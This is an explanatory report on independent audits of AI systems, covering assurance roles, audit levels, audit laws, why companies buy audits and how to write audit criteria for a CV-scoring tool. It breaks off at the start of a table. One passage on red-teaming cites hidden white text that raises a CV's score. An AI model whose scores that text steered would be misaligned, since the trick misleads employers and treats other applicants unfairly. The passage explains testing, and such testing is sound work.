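# Independent audits of AI systems: what they check and who pays for them

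## What an independent AI audit is and who takes part

In an independent audit of an AI system, an outside party checks the system, or the company behind it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion that other people can rely on. The auditor did not build the system, does not sell or use it, and has no stake in the result. These audits are modeled on financial auditing, where investors who cannot inspect a company's books depend on an accountant's opinion of its accounts.

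Suppose a software vendor sells a tool that reads CVs and gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100. The vendor's brochure describes the tool as fair. An employer that receives several thousand applications a year wants to buy it, but worries that it will mark down women or applicants from some ethnic groups. The employer has no good way to find out, because it has not seen the model or the records of how the tool scored earlier applicants, and it has no staff who could interpret them. The vendor may well be telling the truth, but the brochure is weak evidence because a vendor with an unfair tool would make the same claim.

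### The claim, the evidence and the opinion

*We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) describes a financial audit as a relationship between a claim, evidence and an independent opinion, and argues that the same logic applies to AI. Brown works at BABL AI, a firm that sells AI audits, and so has a commercial interest in the argument, but the scheme fits the CV tool well.

An auditor can't test the vendor's claim that "the tool is fair", because people mean different things by fairness and no observation would settle the matter. Brown would replace it with a measurable claim that selection rates stay balanced across demographic groups, within a stated tolerance, according to a named standard. The vendor might now claim that, among the applicants it scored last year, the tool recommended women for interview at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The 80% figure and the method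 of calculating the rates are the criteria against which an auditor measures the tool. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) ask for criteria precise enough that an auditor can form an unambiguous opinion on whether the system meets each one.

The new claim is more precise, but it leaves out age and disability and doesn't cover whether high scorers turn out to be good at the job. A vendor could pass the audit and still sell a tool that the employer would call unfair if it knew everything about it.

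Evidence is whatever information the auditor uses to reach a conclusion. For the CV tool, it would include the log of scores, the code that computed the selection rates, and what the vendor's staff tell the auditor about how they chose the test data. BABL AI's *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools* describes how the firm gathers evidence about real hiring tools. The client company runs the bias tests itself and submits documents. The auditors inspect the documents, interview employees, watch some of the analysis, and examine samples of the test data and results.

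The auditor then issues an opinion, which at BABL AI is a pass, a fail or "minor remediations". This is a professional judgement, and its credibility depends on a method that others can see and challenge and on the ethical and independence rules the auditor must follow. It is not a guarantee, and BABL AI concedes that a company can still lie to its auditors or alter test results in ways they will not detect.

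### The five roles

Accountants defined the roles in such an examination well before anyone applied the idea to hiring software. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is the accountancy profession's general international standard for assurance work on anything other than historical financial information, from value for money to compliance with a law. Assurance here means the confidence that an independent practitioner's conclusion gives to people who cannot check the matter themselves. The IAASB distinguishes five roles, and who fills them in the CV case depends on who orders the audit.

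| Role | Part in the audit | If the vendor orders it | If the employer orders it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Answers for the thing under examination | Vendor | Vendor |
| Measurer or evaluator | Applies the criteria and produces a result | Vendor's data scientists, or a testing firm | A testing firm, or the auditor |
| Engaging party | Agrees the terms with the auditor | Vendor | Employer |
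| Practitioner | Gathers evidence and gives the conclusion | Audit firm | Audit firm |
| Intended users | Make decisions on the basis of the result | Employer and other customers | Employer |

The IAASB allows one organisation to hold several roles. For example, a vendor that orders an audit of its own test results is the responsible party, the measurer and the engaging party. The practitioner, however, cannot be the responsible party, the engaging party or an intended user. The responsible party cannot be the only intended user, because the audit is meant to inform somebody else. If only the vendor will read the report, the vendor and the practitioner may agree to apply the standard's principles, but the practitioner must then restrict the report to the vendor.

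Who fills each role depends on the claim being audited. Suppose the employer decides not to interview anyone who scores under 70. The employer would be the responsible party in an audit of the resulting selection rates, because it chose the cut-off, while the vendor is accountable for the scores.

The table also shows that the party that hires the auditor may not be the one that relies on the report. When the vendor orders the audit, it agrees the terms with the audit firm, and the employer may never speak to the auditor. If the vendor had the tool examined on applications for office jobs but the employer hires nurses, the report could be sound and still be of little help to the employer. The IAASB allows intended users to help decide what the engagement covers but does not require it. Regulators and banks sometimes go further and demand an audit that someone else has to arrange.

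A practitioner may also limit a report to particular users, so an employer that finds a report on a vendor's website should check whether it is one of them. Applicants are in a weaker position than employers. They have the most to lose from a biased score, but when a report has many possible readers, the IAASB lets practitioners limit the intended users to major stakeholders with significant and common interests, which may leave applicants out. Publication helps them somewhat. BABL AI argues that public summaries make it easier for applicants to contest a result or ask for another selection procedure.

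### What separates an audit from similar work

People use the word "audit" loosely in AI. Lam and colleagues found it applied to pressure tests by journalists and pre-release checks by a company's own staff, among other things. Researchers also disagree about how much an audit covers. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) reserves "audit" for checks on a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, and uses "assurance" for work that also looks at how people designed, built and deployed the system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes all of this in an audit, which it defines as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. A buyer therefore learns little from the word "audit" and has to ask who did the work and whether they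 reached a conclusion against criteria.

A test of a CV tool by the vendor's own ethics team is an internal review. The team probably knows the tool better than any outsider will, but it works for the company that wants to sell it. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. The paper calls internal checks "first-party" audits, and checks by a customer, or by someone the customer hires, "second-party" audits. A "third-party" audit is done by an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically for that purpose.

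These labels do not correspond exactly to the five roles. An outside firm hired by the employer would count as second-party in this scheme, even if it is independent of the vendor. Some writers call a firm hired by the vendor third-party, while others deny that it provides external oversight because the vendor pays it. Lam and colleagues would allow the audited company to pay the auditor if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. Raji and colleagues conclude that the specific arrangements matter more than the label, which seems right.

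Evaluation is a wider term, which Brundage and colleagues use for any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation running it. They use "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. An audit can include both. A laboratory that runs 10,000 CVs through the tool and publishes the selection rates has done a useful evaluation, but it has not told the employer whether those rates are good enough or taken responsibility for a conclusion the employer can act on. Brown calls assurance a layer above testing, in which an independent practitioner judges the evidence from the tests.

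In red-teaming, testers play the attacker and try to make a system misbehave. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) follows the US cybersecurity agency CISA in treating it as part of testing, evaluation, verification and validation. A red team working on a CV-screening tool might discover that white text hidden on a white page raises a CV's score. That would be useful to the employer, but a list of successful attacks doesn't measure how often the tool treats women worse than men, and if the testers find none, they may only have run out of time or ideas.

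In consulting, as the IAASB describes it, the consultant and client agree the scope of the work, which is generally for the client's use alone. An "agreed-upon procedures" engagement is closer to an audit. The accountant carries out steps agreed with the client and reports the factual findings, with no conclusion. An auditor has to decide which steps are necessary and may need to add more when something looks wrong. The IAASB warns accountants against misusing the words "assurance", "audit" or "review" in reports on other kinds of work, but AI consultancies outside the profession are not bound by such a rule. Even among specialists, consulting and auditing can be hard to separate. BABL AI gives companies guidance when their testing is not yet ready for an audit, and some of those companies presumably come back to BABL AI for the audit.

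Certification can mean several things. The most common source of confusion is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, risk processes and documentation. A certificate means that the organisation's management system conforms to the standard. Brown points out that a company with excellent governance documents can still deploy a hiring model with biased outputs, which a management-system audit will not catch. Other certificates cover a particular product. BABL AI describes its hiring-tool audits as compliance audits, certifications and bias audits, so an employer who receives a certificate should find out what the certifier examined. Impact assessments cause less confusion, since they usually produce an open-ended list of risks rather than a finding that a system has passed or failed.

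An outside investigation needs nobody's permission. A reporter could apply for jobs through the CV tool with pairs of fictitious CVs, identical except for the applicant's name, and publish the difference in outcomes. The vendor cannot limit what the reporter tests or suppress the findings. Raji and colleagues credit such investigations with lawsuits, moratoriums and product recalls, but note that by convention they do not count as audits. Lam and colleagues agree, because the investigators lack adequate access to the system. They also distinguish the two by purpose, since an investigator wants to expose a fault and shame the company into fixing it, while an auditor gives outsiders a basis for relying on the system if it meets the criteria.

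### Reasonable and limited assurance

The IAASB recognises two levels of assurance, which offer different amounts of confidence in a claim. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion, for example that the vendor has correctly reported its selection rates. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and concludes only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the reported rates are materially misstated. Misstatements include both errors and omissions, whether intentional or not, so a vendor that left one ethnic group out of its results could be misstating its rates.

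Reasonable assurance can take much more work than limited assurance. For limited assurance on the CV tool, an auditor might question the vendor's staff and check whether the quarterly selection rates follow a plausible trend. For reasonable assurance, the auditor might also recalculate the rates from the original records and test whether the vendor's safeguards against bad data worked as they should.

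Neither limited nor reasonable assurance corresponds to a percentage. Limited assurance covers a wide range, from a level that increases users' confidence by clearly more than an inconsequential amount to one just short of reasonable assurance. The practitioner therefore has to summarise the procedures in the report, and readers need that summary to judge how much confidence to place in the conclusion. Reasonable assurance is still less than certainty, because auditors test samples and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, so a vague claim such as "the tool is fair" cannot be assured at either level.

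The level of assurance an audit needs depends on how much harm a wrong conclusion could do to the people relying on it. The European Commission chose reasonable assurance for the audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of very large online platforms.

An audit at either level can take one of two forms. In an attestation engagement, the vendor or another party measures the tool and the auditor checks the reported result. In a direct engagement, the auditor measures the tool and reports the result.

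### Where the practice came from

In the 2010s academics, journalists and campaigners began testing deployed algorithms on their own initiative. One of the best known tests, Gender Shades (2018), compared how well commercial face-analysis products worked on people of different sex and skin colour. Companies began to commission audits too. Facebook hired a non-profit, Business for Social Responsibility, to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar in 2018. The hiring-software company HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA for an audit that Raji and colleagues cite as a warning about letting the client control publication. Laws requiring audits followed, starting with New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 on automated hiring tools.

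The accountancy profession is still deciding how much to add for AI. According to the IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), the board discussed in June 2026 whether to add AI assurance to the technology matters it tracks. Its staff have also been studying the kinds of assurance work practitioners do under ISAE 3000, with recommendations due at the board's December 2026 meeting.

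## Why companies buy audits

Auditors describe clients who are preparing for a law that has not taken effect, helping a customer comply with one, or worrying about their reputation. Very few laws so far require a company to hire an outside auditor, though people who work in AI governance often say that companies buy audits mainly for compliance. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) also links demand to the law, but its forecast covers software for managing AI rather than audits. It predicts that spending on AI governance will rise from $492 million in 2026 to more than $1 billion by 2030 as regulation spreads to 75% of the world's economies.

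### What the law requires

The table lists laws that often come up in discussions of AI audits, with their status in early December 2026. Only the first three always require an outside auditor.

| Law and status | Who needs an audit | Must the auditor be external? | What the company must publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144, in force since July 2023 | Employers and employment agencies using automated tools to hire or promote | Yes, every year | Results of the bias audit |
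| EU Digital Services Act, in force | Very large online platforms and search engines | Yes, every year | Audit report, minus confidential parts |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, from January 2028 | Large developers of frontier AI models | Yes, every year | Summary and redacted report |
| EU AI Act rules on high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Makers of high-risk systems | Only for some biometric systems and regulated products | No audit report, but most stand-alone systems need an entry in an EU database |
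| Colorado SB 26-189, due in January 2027 | Nobody | No | No audit report, but consumers receive notices |
| California regulations on automated employment decisions, in force since October 2025 | Nobody | No | Nothing |
| California and New York laws on frontier AI, both enacted | Nobody | No | The developer's own safety framework and reports |

Two of the three strict laws apply to only a few companies. The Digital Services Act covers online services of all sizes, but it requires yearly audits only of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The Illinois act requires audits only of developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the law firm Cooley, Illinois is the first US state to require yearly independent audits of such developers, and the California and New York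 frontier laws do not require them. Vietnam's AI law goes further than any of these in one respect, by requiring audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment.

Colorado appears in lists of audit laws because of its 2024 AI Act, which supporters billed as the country's first comprehensive AI law. The act never required an outside audit. It required companies to do impact assessments of their high-risk systems, which they could do themselves, and the state repealed it in May 2026 before it took effect. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the replacement drops the impact assessments and leaves duties on transparency, documentation and consumer rights when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about someone.

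The new Colorado law should take effect on 1 January 2027. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) says that date depends on whether the attorney general finishes the necessary rules in time. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) says a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the law.

California's employment regulations give employers a good reason to test automated tools for bias, but don't require them to test or to use an outside auditor. The regulations apply the state's existing discrimination law to these tools and make employers keep the relevant records for four years. If a rejected applicant brings a claim, the court can consider whether the employer tested the tool for bias, how good and how recent the testing was, and what the employer did about the results.

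### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. For most kinds of stand-alone system, the provider carries out the assessment itself, although people often assume that every high-risk system needs an external one.

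Under Article 43 of the Act, the procedure depends on what the system does. Annex III lists eight areas in which stand-alone systems can be high-risk. In seven of them, including employment, education, credit and law enforcement, the provider follows a procedure called internal control. The provider checks its own quality-management system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity, and attaches the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. The CV-scoring tool from the previous section falls in this group, so its vendor would not need an outside assessor.

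The eighth area is biometrics, for example systems that identify people at a distance by their faces. A provider may assess its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are technical standards the EU recognises as a way of meeting the law, or equivalent specifications from the European Commission. Otherwise a notified body, an outside organisation approved by a national authority, must examine the provider's quality-management system and technical documentation. When the customer is a police or immigration authority, a public regulator does this instead. If neither the standards nor the specifications are ready when the rules start to apply, every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need an external assessment.

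AI can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that the EU already regulates, such as a medical device or a lift. This applies only where the law on that product already requires an outside assessment, so external checks are normal in this group. The assessor considers the AI requirements as part of the existing procedure. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it has followed all the relevant standards, but those standards must then cover the AI Act's requirements too.

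The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of them would have applied. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The main reason for the delay was that the harmonised standards were late, so companies had no settled benchmark for showing that they complied. The amendments also moved machinery out of the main regime, so AI in machines will mostly follow the EU's machinery rules. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the Act.

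The AI Act does not require a vendor to buy an outside audit of its CV tool. A vendor that gives the Act as its reason for buying one today is preparing for a duty that is a year away and that its own staff could fulfil. The audit may still be sensible, because the vendor is answerable if it wrongly declares conformity.

### What auditors report about their clients

The most direct evidence on motives comes from Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024), in *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*. They interviewed 34 people at 23 organisations in seven countries, all of whom carried out or coordinated reviews of companies' AI ethics or governance. Most named regulation as a reason for commissioning audits. Reputation came second, and there was much less agreement that investors or corporate boards mattered. Some interviewees also credited one or two senior leaders who believed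 in the work.

This is weaker support for the compliance explanation than it first appears. The interviews took place between April and August 2022, when the EU AI Act, by far the law mentioned most often, was only a draft. Clients were preparing for possible regulation. One American auditor expected companies not to "feel the heat for several years", pointing to how little effort had followed the EU's data-protection law. Almost all the audit reports were for internal readers, and Schiff and colleagues compare many of them to consulting documents. Companies that needed to prove compliance to a regulator would presumably have wanted reports they could hand over.

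Two official British studies point to reputation as the main reason companies buy AI assurance. *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), from a group of UK regulators called the DRCF, draws on interviews with firms that sell assurance. Many of them said their customers bought it mainly to protect their reputation, though foreign laws, such as the EU AI Act and New York's rules on hiring tools, were becoming a more common reason. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, concludes that most users seek assurance to reduce reputational risk. That conclusion comes from an economic analysis, not from DSIT's separate survey of 1,347 business leaders. Reputation may rank high in Britain because the country has no general law requiring AI audits.

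New York City is a better test because a legal duty to audit has been in force there since 2023. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners during the law's first six months. Several auditors complained about the law's loose scope, and one said the "first hurdle" was clients asking whether an audit was a good use of resources. Many clients could decide against one, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. The researchers found 19 published audits in a city with many thousands of employers. Five of the 19 came from vendors, to whom the law does not apply.

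Compliance is only part of the explanation, since vendors published audits without being required to and many employers published nothing. A legal duty that carries small fines and is easy to avoid evidently creates only a little demand, though auditors have used it to sell other services. Several of those interviewed offered wider advice on responsible AI, which two of them described as more lucrative than audits. Groves and colleagues found no sign that the interests of job applicants, whom the law is supposed to protect, had much influence on the audits. One interviewee said the firm could not satisfy both applicants and the enterprise because their needs were too different.

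This evidence is fairly weak. Most of the interviewees sell audits or related services, so they are reporting what clients told them or what they inferred, and clients may prefer to mention their values rather than their concerns about legal risk. The samples are small, and the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts. Schiff and colleagues invited 100 people, and 34 took part. The interviews also predate most of the laws in the table. The interviews are good enough to show that both regulation and reputation matter, but not to rank them with any confidence.

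Surveys of companies are larger but not much more reliable. Schellman (2026), an American audit firm, commissioned a survey of 525 professionals at companies with at least 500 employees. More of them credited AI governance with improving internal efficiency (57%) than with making the company readier for new regulations (49%), and 39% reported more trust from customers. These figures are about governance programmes in general, and Schellman sells audits of them. In the same survey, 74% believed their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit today. Yet Global Legal Post's *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit* describes a 2026 survey by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton in which 78% of executives lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent AI audit within 90 days. The two questions differ, but the gap is a reason not to rely on either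 figure.

Regulation, including regulation that companies only expect, is one of the two main reasons clients give auditors for buying an audit, and its share has probably grown since 2022. But very little of the demand comes from companies required by statute to buy one.

### Customers, insurers, investors and boards

*Auditing of AI* (2024) attributes demand for audits to both outside pressure, such as laws and public expectations, and companies' own needs. A software vendor often faces both in the procurement questionnaire, a list of questions that a large customer sends before buying. The questions might now include whether anyone has tested the product for bias and whether the vendor holds a certificate for how it manages AI. A vendor with 200 customers can answer each list separately or pay for one audit and send everyone the report.

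This may be why vendors in New York published audits that the law did not require of them. An employer there needs a bias audit but usually has neither the model nor all the data, and one auditor told Groves and colleagues that getting vendors to cooperate was among the biggest obstacles to compliance. A vendor that already has an audit therefore has an advantage. Because the audit fulfills the employer's legal duty and also helps the vendor win sales, it could support either side of the argument over whether companies buy audits to comply with the law. According to DRCF, some assurance firms have their clients write access to models and data into contracts with suppliers.

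The kind of audit a company wants also depends on how it will use the results. Brundage and colleagues separate audits that reduce a company's own uncertainty from audits that make its promises credible to people who have little reason to trust it. A vendor can use a fairly light review to find out whether its tool is ready to sell, but to convince a sceptical customer, it needs an auditor with more access and a stricter method.

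Defence and security provides the clearest example of customers who want audits for reasons beyond compliance. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 interviews with British officials and suppliers. Demand came partly from policy requirements, but also from the wish for AI that works, the severe consequences of errors, and the need to check suppliers' claims. Organisations used outside assessors because they lacked skilled staff or wanted an independent test. The police, for example, had the National Physical Laboratory test their live facial recognition for accuracy and bias. Intelligence agencies, which have more expertise, do most of the work in-house. Even in this sector, one interviewee described a perception that assurance delays delivery while everyone else is moving quickly.

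Governments could make audits more common by asking for them whenever they buy AI. *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, by Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil-society groups, lists government procurement among the ways to raise demand. It is less clear how much private procurement contributes now. Schellman's chief executive claims that customers and business partners increasingly want proof, but in the firm's survey only 36% of boards regularly discussed the risks of AI bought from other companies.

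Insurance should also give companies a reason to buy audits. *Understanding AI insurance and the role it plays in AI assurance*, from the British technology trade association techUK, explains that insurers price a policy based on the type of system, the decisions it makes, the harm it could do and the safeguards around it. A company with good evidence of its safeguards should pay less, and an audit is one way to supply that evidence. If the audit costs less than the company saves on premiums, buying one makes financial sense even when no regulator requires it.

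So far, insurance is mostly a potential reason to buy audits. Some insurers are reluctant to cover AI at all. Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions* reports that one of them, Mosaic, said the technology was too much of a "black box" to establish liability. Insurers need trustworthy audits before they can base prices on them, but audit firms need paying customers to build a record that insurers would trust. For this reason, Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* concludes that insurance is not "a ready-made lever". It also predicts that insurance will deal mainly with legal liability rather than with every kind of harm. A LawAI blog post says that checks for insurers could become box-ticking. Its author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the start-up behind the AIUC-1 audit standard, and so has an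 interest in the market's success.

Investors and boards are mentioned more often in arguments for audits than in accounts of who ordered them. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, as saying that assurance can signal to investors that a company has reduced its risk of expensive failures. That is a plausible reason to buy an audit, but it doesn't show that investors are asking for audits. In the Grant Thornton survey, 48% of boards had set no expectations for AI governance, even though three-quarters had approved major investments in AI.

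### Why safety alone sells few audits

A British army unit that buys a faulty AI system will suffer from the fault, so it has good reason to pay for a check. The vendor of a CV-screening tool has less reason to. If the tool marks down good applicants from one ethnic group, those applicants lose out and will probably never find out why nobody called them. The employer misses some good staff too, but it won't notice. The vendor would pay for the audit and any repairs, while most of the benefit would go to people who are not its customers. DSIT found that the public worries about only a limited range of AI risks, so consumers' buying decisions don't clearly show businesses which risks to reduce.

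Buyers also struggle to tell a good audit from a poor one. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil-liberties group, warns in its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is notoriously difficult to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. If specialists find this hard, an HR manager comparing two reports has little chance of telling which auditor did better work. Accreditation could help, but Burges Salmon's *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap* notes that the UK's accreditation service has not accredited any of the existing certifications for AI assurance. In New York, Groves and colleagues found that published audits ranged from only the statistics the law requires to extensive assessments of how a company manages its algorithms.

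A careful auditor therefore has trouble charging for the extra care. Suppose one firm offers to audit the CV tool in a week, and another offers to do it in three months for ten times the fee. If customers will accept either report, the vendor saves money by choosing the first firm, and would choose it even knowing that the second would find more problems. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups often looked for shortcuts such as a familiar brand or a certification mark, which a superficial audit can supply as well as a thorough one.

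An audit can also create legal exposure. Suppose an auditor reports that the CV tool recommends women at 65% of the rate for men, and the vendor takes a year to fix it. A woman rejected by an employer during that year may be able to obtain the report in a lawsuit and use it to show that the company knew about the disparity. Some of the New York auditors said that published audits could support civil suits or regulatory action, although one thought that an individual applicant would find it close to impossible to prove a case. Cooley similarly warns frontier developers that an audit report could guide regulators to unresolved risks and to gaps between a company's policies and its practice.

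Companies can try to limit the exposure by hiring the auditor through their lawyers, so that legal privilege, which protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, covers the findings. But a company that shows the report to its customers generally gives up the protection. Some vendors also worry that an auditor will expose the inner workings of a proprietary system. Partnership on AI's *Can assurance help build AI systems that we can trust* lists this among the reasons demand has stalled. At a workshop Partnership on AI ran, 46% of 76 respondents picked legislation as a promising way to raise demand, more than chose any other measure, including legal protection for companies with assured systems.

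Avoiding an audit also carries legal risk. Under US discrimination law, an employer can be liable for unequal outcomes it never intended, so not knowing about them is a poor defence. California's regulations also make a lack of bias testing relevant to a discrimination claim. A company is probably in the worst position if it has a bad result in writing and has done nothing about it, so it would do well to set aside money and staff for fixing problems before it commissions an audit.

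Auditors reasonably argue that a serious audit also tells a vendor how well its product works. An auditor in Singapore told Schiff and colleagues that companies may start out afraid of the press or regulators, but soon also want to avoid using models that are "just not good". Other auditors measured their success partly by improvements in accuracy, and occasionally by commercial figures such as customer retention. One said that removing 20 input variables from a client's model and adjusting its settings had greatly reduced disparity between groups.

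The reply is strongest for audits that go well beyond the legal minimum, since selection rates alone don't show whether the CV tool picks good staff. A vendor that only wants to improve its product could also ask its own data scientists or a consultant, and nobody outside the company would see the results. An independent auditor adds a willingness to examine what the client would rather not. Some of the New York clients had no data on ethnicity or gender and took this as proof that their tools could not be biased. Another had no gender data and assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half the US population is.

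## Choosing what to audit and against which criteria

Once a vendor decides to buy an audit, it agrees with the auditor on what to examine (one system in one use, a family of products, or the organisation that makes them) and then on the criteria. They make both choices before anyone gathers evidence, and these choices largely determine how much readers can conclude from a favourable report.

### The subject of the audit

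Suppose the vendor of the CV-scoring tool sells one version to hospitals and another to banks. The narrowest audit would cover the hospital version as one hospital group uses it to shortlist nurses. The auditor could examine real applicants' scores, and the hospital group would get a conclusion about the tool it relies on. The report would be of little use to a bank and could go out of date as soon as the vendor updated the model. It would also leave out what recruiters do with the scores, unless the parties agreed to include that.

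An audit of the whole product family costs less per customer and gives the vendor one report to show everyone. But the auditor will probably test only some versions or pool the results, and either can hide a bad version. Suppose hospitals use one version to score applicants for nursing jobs, and banks use another. At the hospitals, 200 of 500 men (40%) and 600 of 2,000 women (30%) score high enough for an interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. At the banks, 500 of 2,000 men (25%) and 560 of 2,000 women (28%) score high enough. The pooled rates are 28% for men and 29% for women, which hides the gap at the hospitals.

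An audit of the organisation examines how the vendor approves new products, trains its staff and handles complaints. It can give some reassurance about products the vendor has not built yet, and it may be the only practical choice for companies that, as Lam and colleagues note, rely on dozens or hundreds of algorithms. But it doesn't measure how any of those algorithms treats applicants. The auditor could confirm that a manager signed off the bias test for the hospital version without finding out that the test was badly designed.

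Even with a single system, the parties have to decide what counts as part of it. Lam and colleagues give the example of a hiring tool that lists candidates over several pages, where recruiters are much more likely to contact the people on the first page. An auditor who examined only the model's pass rates would miss this difference. Their method therefore begins with a scoping step, in which the auditor learns how the tool works and what surrounds it through a questionnaire or staff interviews.

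### Turning "the tool is fair" into a claim

An auditor must first define fairness to test the claim that a hiring tool is fair, because the word has several meanings. One auditor might compare how many men and women pass the screening, while another might check whether the scores predict job performance equally well for both.

The vendor can repair the claim in four steps:

1. **Metric.** "The tool recommends women and men for interview at similar rates." The rate is the number of people recommended divided by the number who applied. "Recommended" needs a definition too, say a score of 70 or more.
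2. **Population.** The claim now covers applicants for nursing jobs at the hospital group who stated their sex as male or female. The vendor can no longer mix in the banks' results.
3. **Tolerance.** "Similar" becomes "no less than 80% of the rate for men", a threshold from US employment guidelines. The hospital version, at 75%, would fail. With a tolerance of 70%, it would pass without any change to the tool.
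4. **Period.** The claim covers 1 January to 30 June 2026 and names the version in use, so the vendor can't choose a good month or rely on results from an older model.

The result reads:

> Between 1 January and 30 June 2026, version 4.2 of the tool gave women a score of 70 or more at a rate at least 80% of that for men, among applicants for nursing jobs at the hospital group who stated their sex as male or female.

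Nobody would put this sentence in a brochure, but an auditor can find out whether it is true.

### The five tests of suitable criteria

A precise claim can still be a poor basis for an audit. ISAE 3000, the IAASB's assurance standard, requires suitable criteria, which must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, explains each of these characteristics. The rewritten claim meets some of them better than others.

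Relevant criteria help the intended users make a decision. A claim about sex discrimination in nursing recruitment would be relevant to a hospital group worried about that problem, but not to a bank.

Criteria are complete if they omit nothing that could affect the conclusion, and incompleteness is the claim's main weakness. If a third of applicants did not state their sex, the reported rates might be quite different from the true ones, so the criteria should require the vendor to disclose how many people it excluded. The claim also covers only sex, which is acceptable in an audit of sex discrimination but not in one the vendor plans to present as a general bias audit.

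Reliable criteria lead similarly qualified auditors to reasonably consistent results. The claim being audited nearly meets this standard, but it should specify what happens when someone applies twice or withdraws.

Criteria are neutral if they don't favor a particular conclusion. An auditor can't judge this from their wording alone, because the vendor may have calculated its rates for several periods and tolerances and then picked a combination that passed. The auditor should ask when the vendor chose the period and tolerance, and ideally the parties would agree on both before seeing the results.

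Criteria are understandable when readers are unlikely to interpret them in different ways. Some readers might take 80% to mean that the tool is 80% fair or that 80% of women get an interview, so the report should include a worked example.

ICAEW leaves the relative weight of the five tests to the auditor's professional judgement. The intended users must also have access to the criteria. If the criteria are defined only in a contract between the vendor and the hospital group, a bank that receives the report can't tell which criteria the tool met.

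### Established criteria and criteria written for one audit

Accountants auditing company accounts rarely have to assess their criteria in detail, because they use established ones, which come from a law or from a recognised expert body that follows a transparent process. An auditor may presume that established criteria are suitable if they are relevant to the report's users and nothing suggests otherwise. When no suitable criteria exist, the parties develop some for the engagement, and the auditor has to judge whether they are suitable.

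Brown says most technical criteria for AI still fall in this group because the right measure of bias depends on the use, the community and the law, and because nobody has standardised safety criteria for systems that generate text or images. Brown adds that the outputs of many AI systems vary from one run to the next, and that auditors have no settled rule for how many to sample.

According to Brown, most of the requirements in the first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act concerned procedures, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk, and the large accountancy firms could handle those. There were hardly any criteria for the behaviour of the algorithms themselves, so each firm developed its own from the text of the law and its own idea of sufficient evidence. Two platforms could therefore receive the same conclusion after meeting different standards.

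A law is often too vague to serve as audit criteria on its own. ICAEW suggests asking whether two materially different accounts of the same facts could both comply with it. If they could, the company should write down how it has interpreted the law, and the auditor's opinion should refer to that document as well as to the law. For New York City's law on hiring tools, Lam and colleagues wrote 14 criteria. Eight concern the statistics, including one that requires the company to define what counts as a positive outcome for an applicant. The other six cover risk assessment and governance, which the law doesn't mention. One of these requires the company to have someone accountable for bias who has enough influence to get the product changed.

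People also disagree about who should write the criteria. Lam and colleagues warn that companies could shape standards to suit themselves. NYSSCPA's *CPA Canada, AICPA Report Highlights Importance of Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2025) describes a report in which the US and Canadian accountancy bodies call for accountants to take an active part. Auditors know what they can check, but they also earn money from audits against the criteria they write.

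### What a pass shows under the main published criteria

A company that doesn't want to write its own criteria can choose from several published sets, which differ a great deal in what the assessor looks at.

| Criteria | What the assessor examines | What a pass shows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
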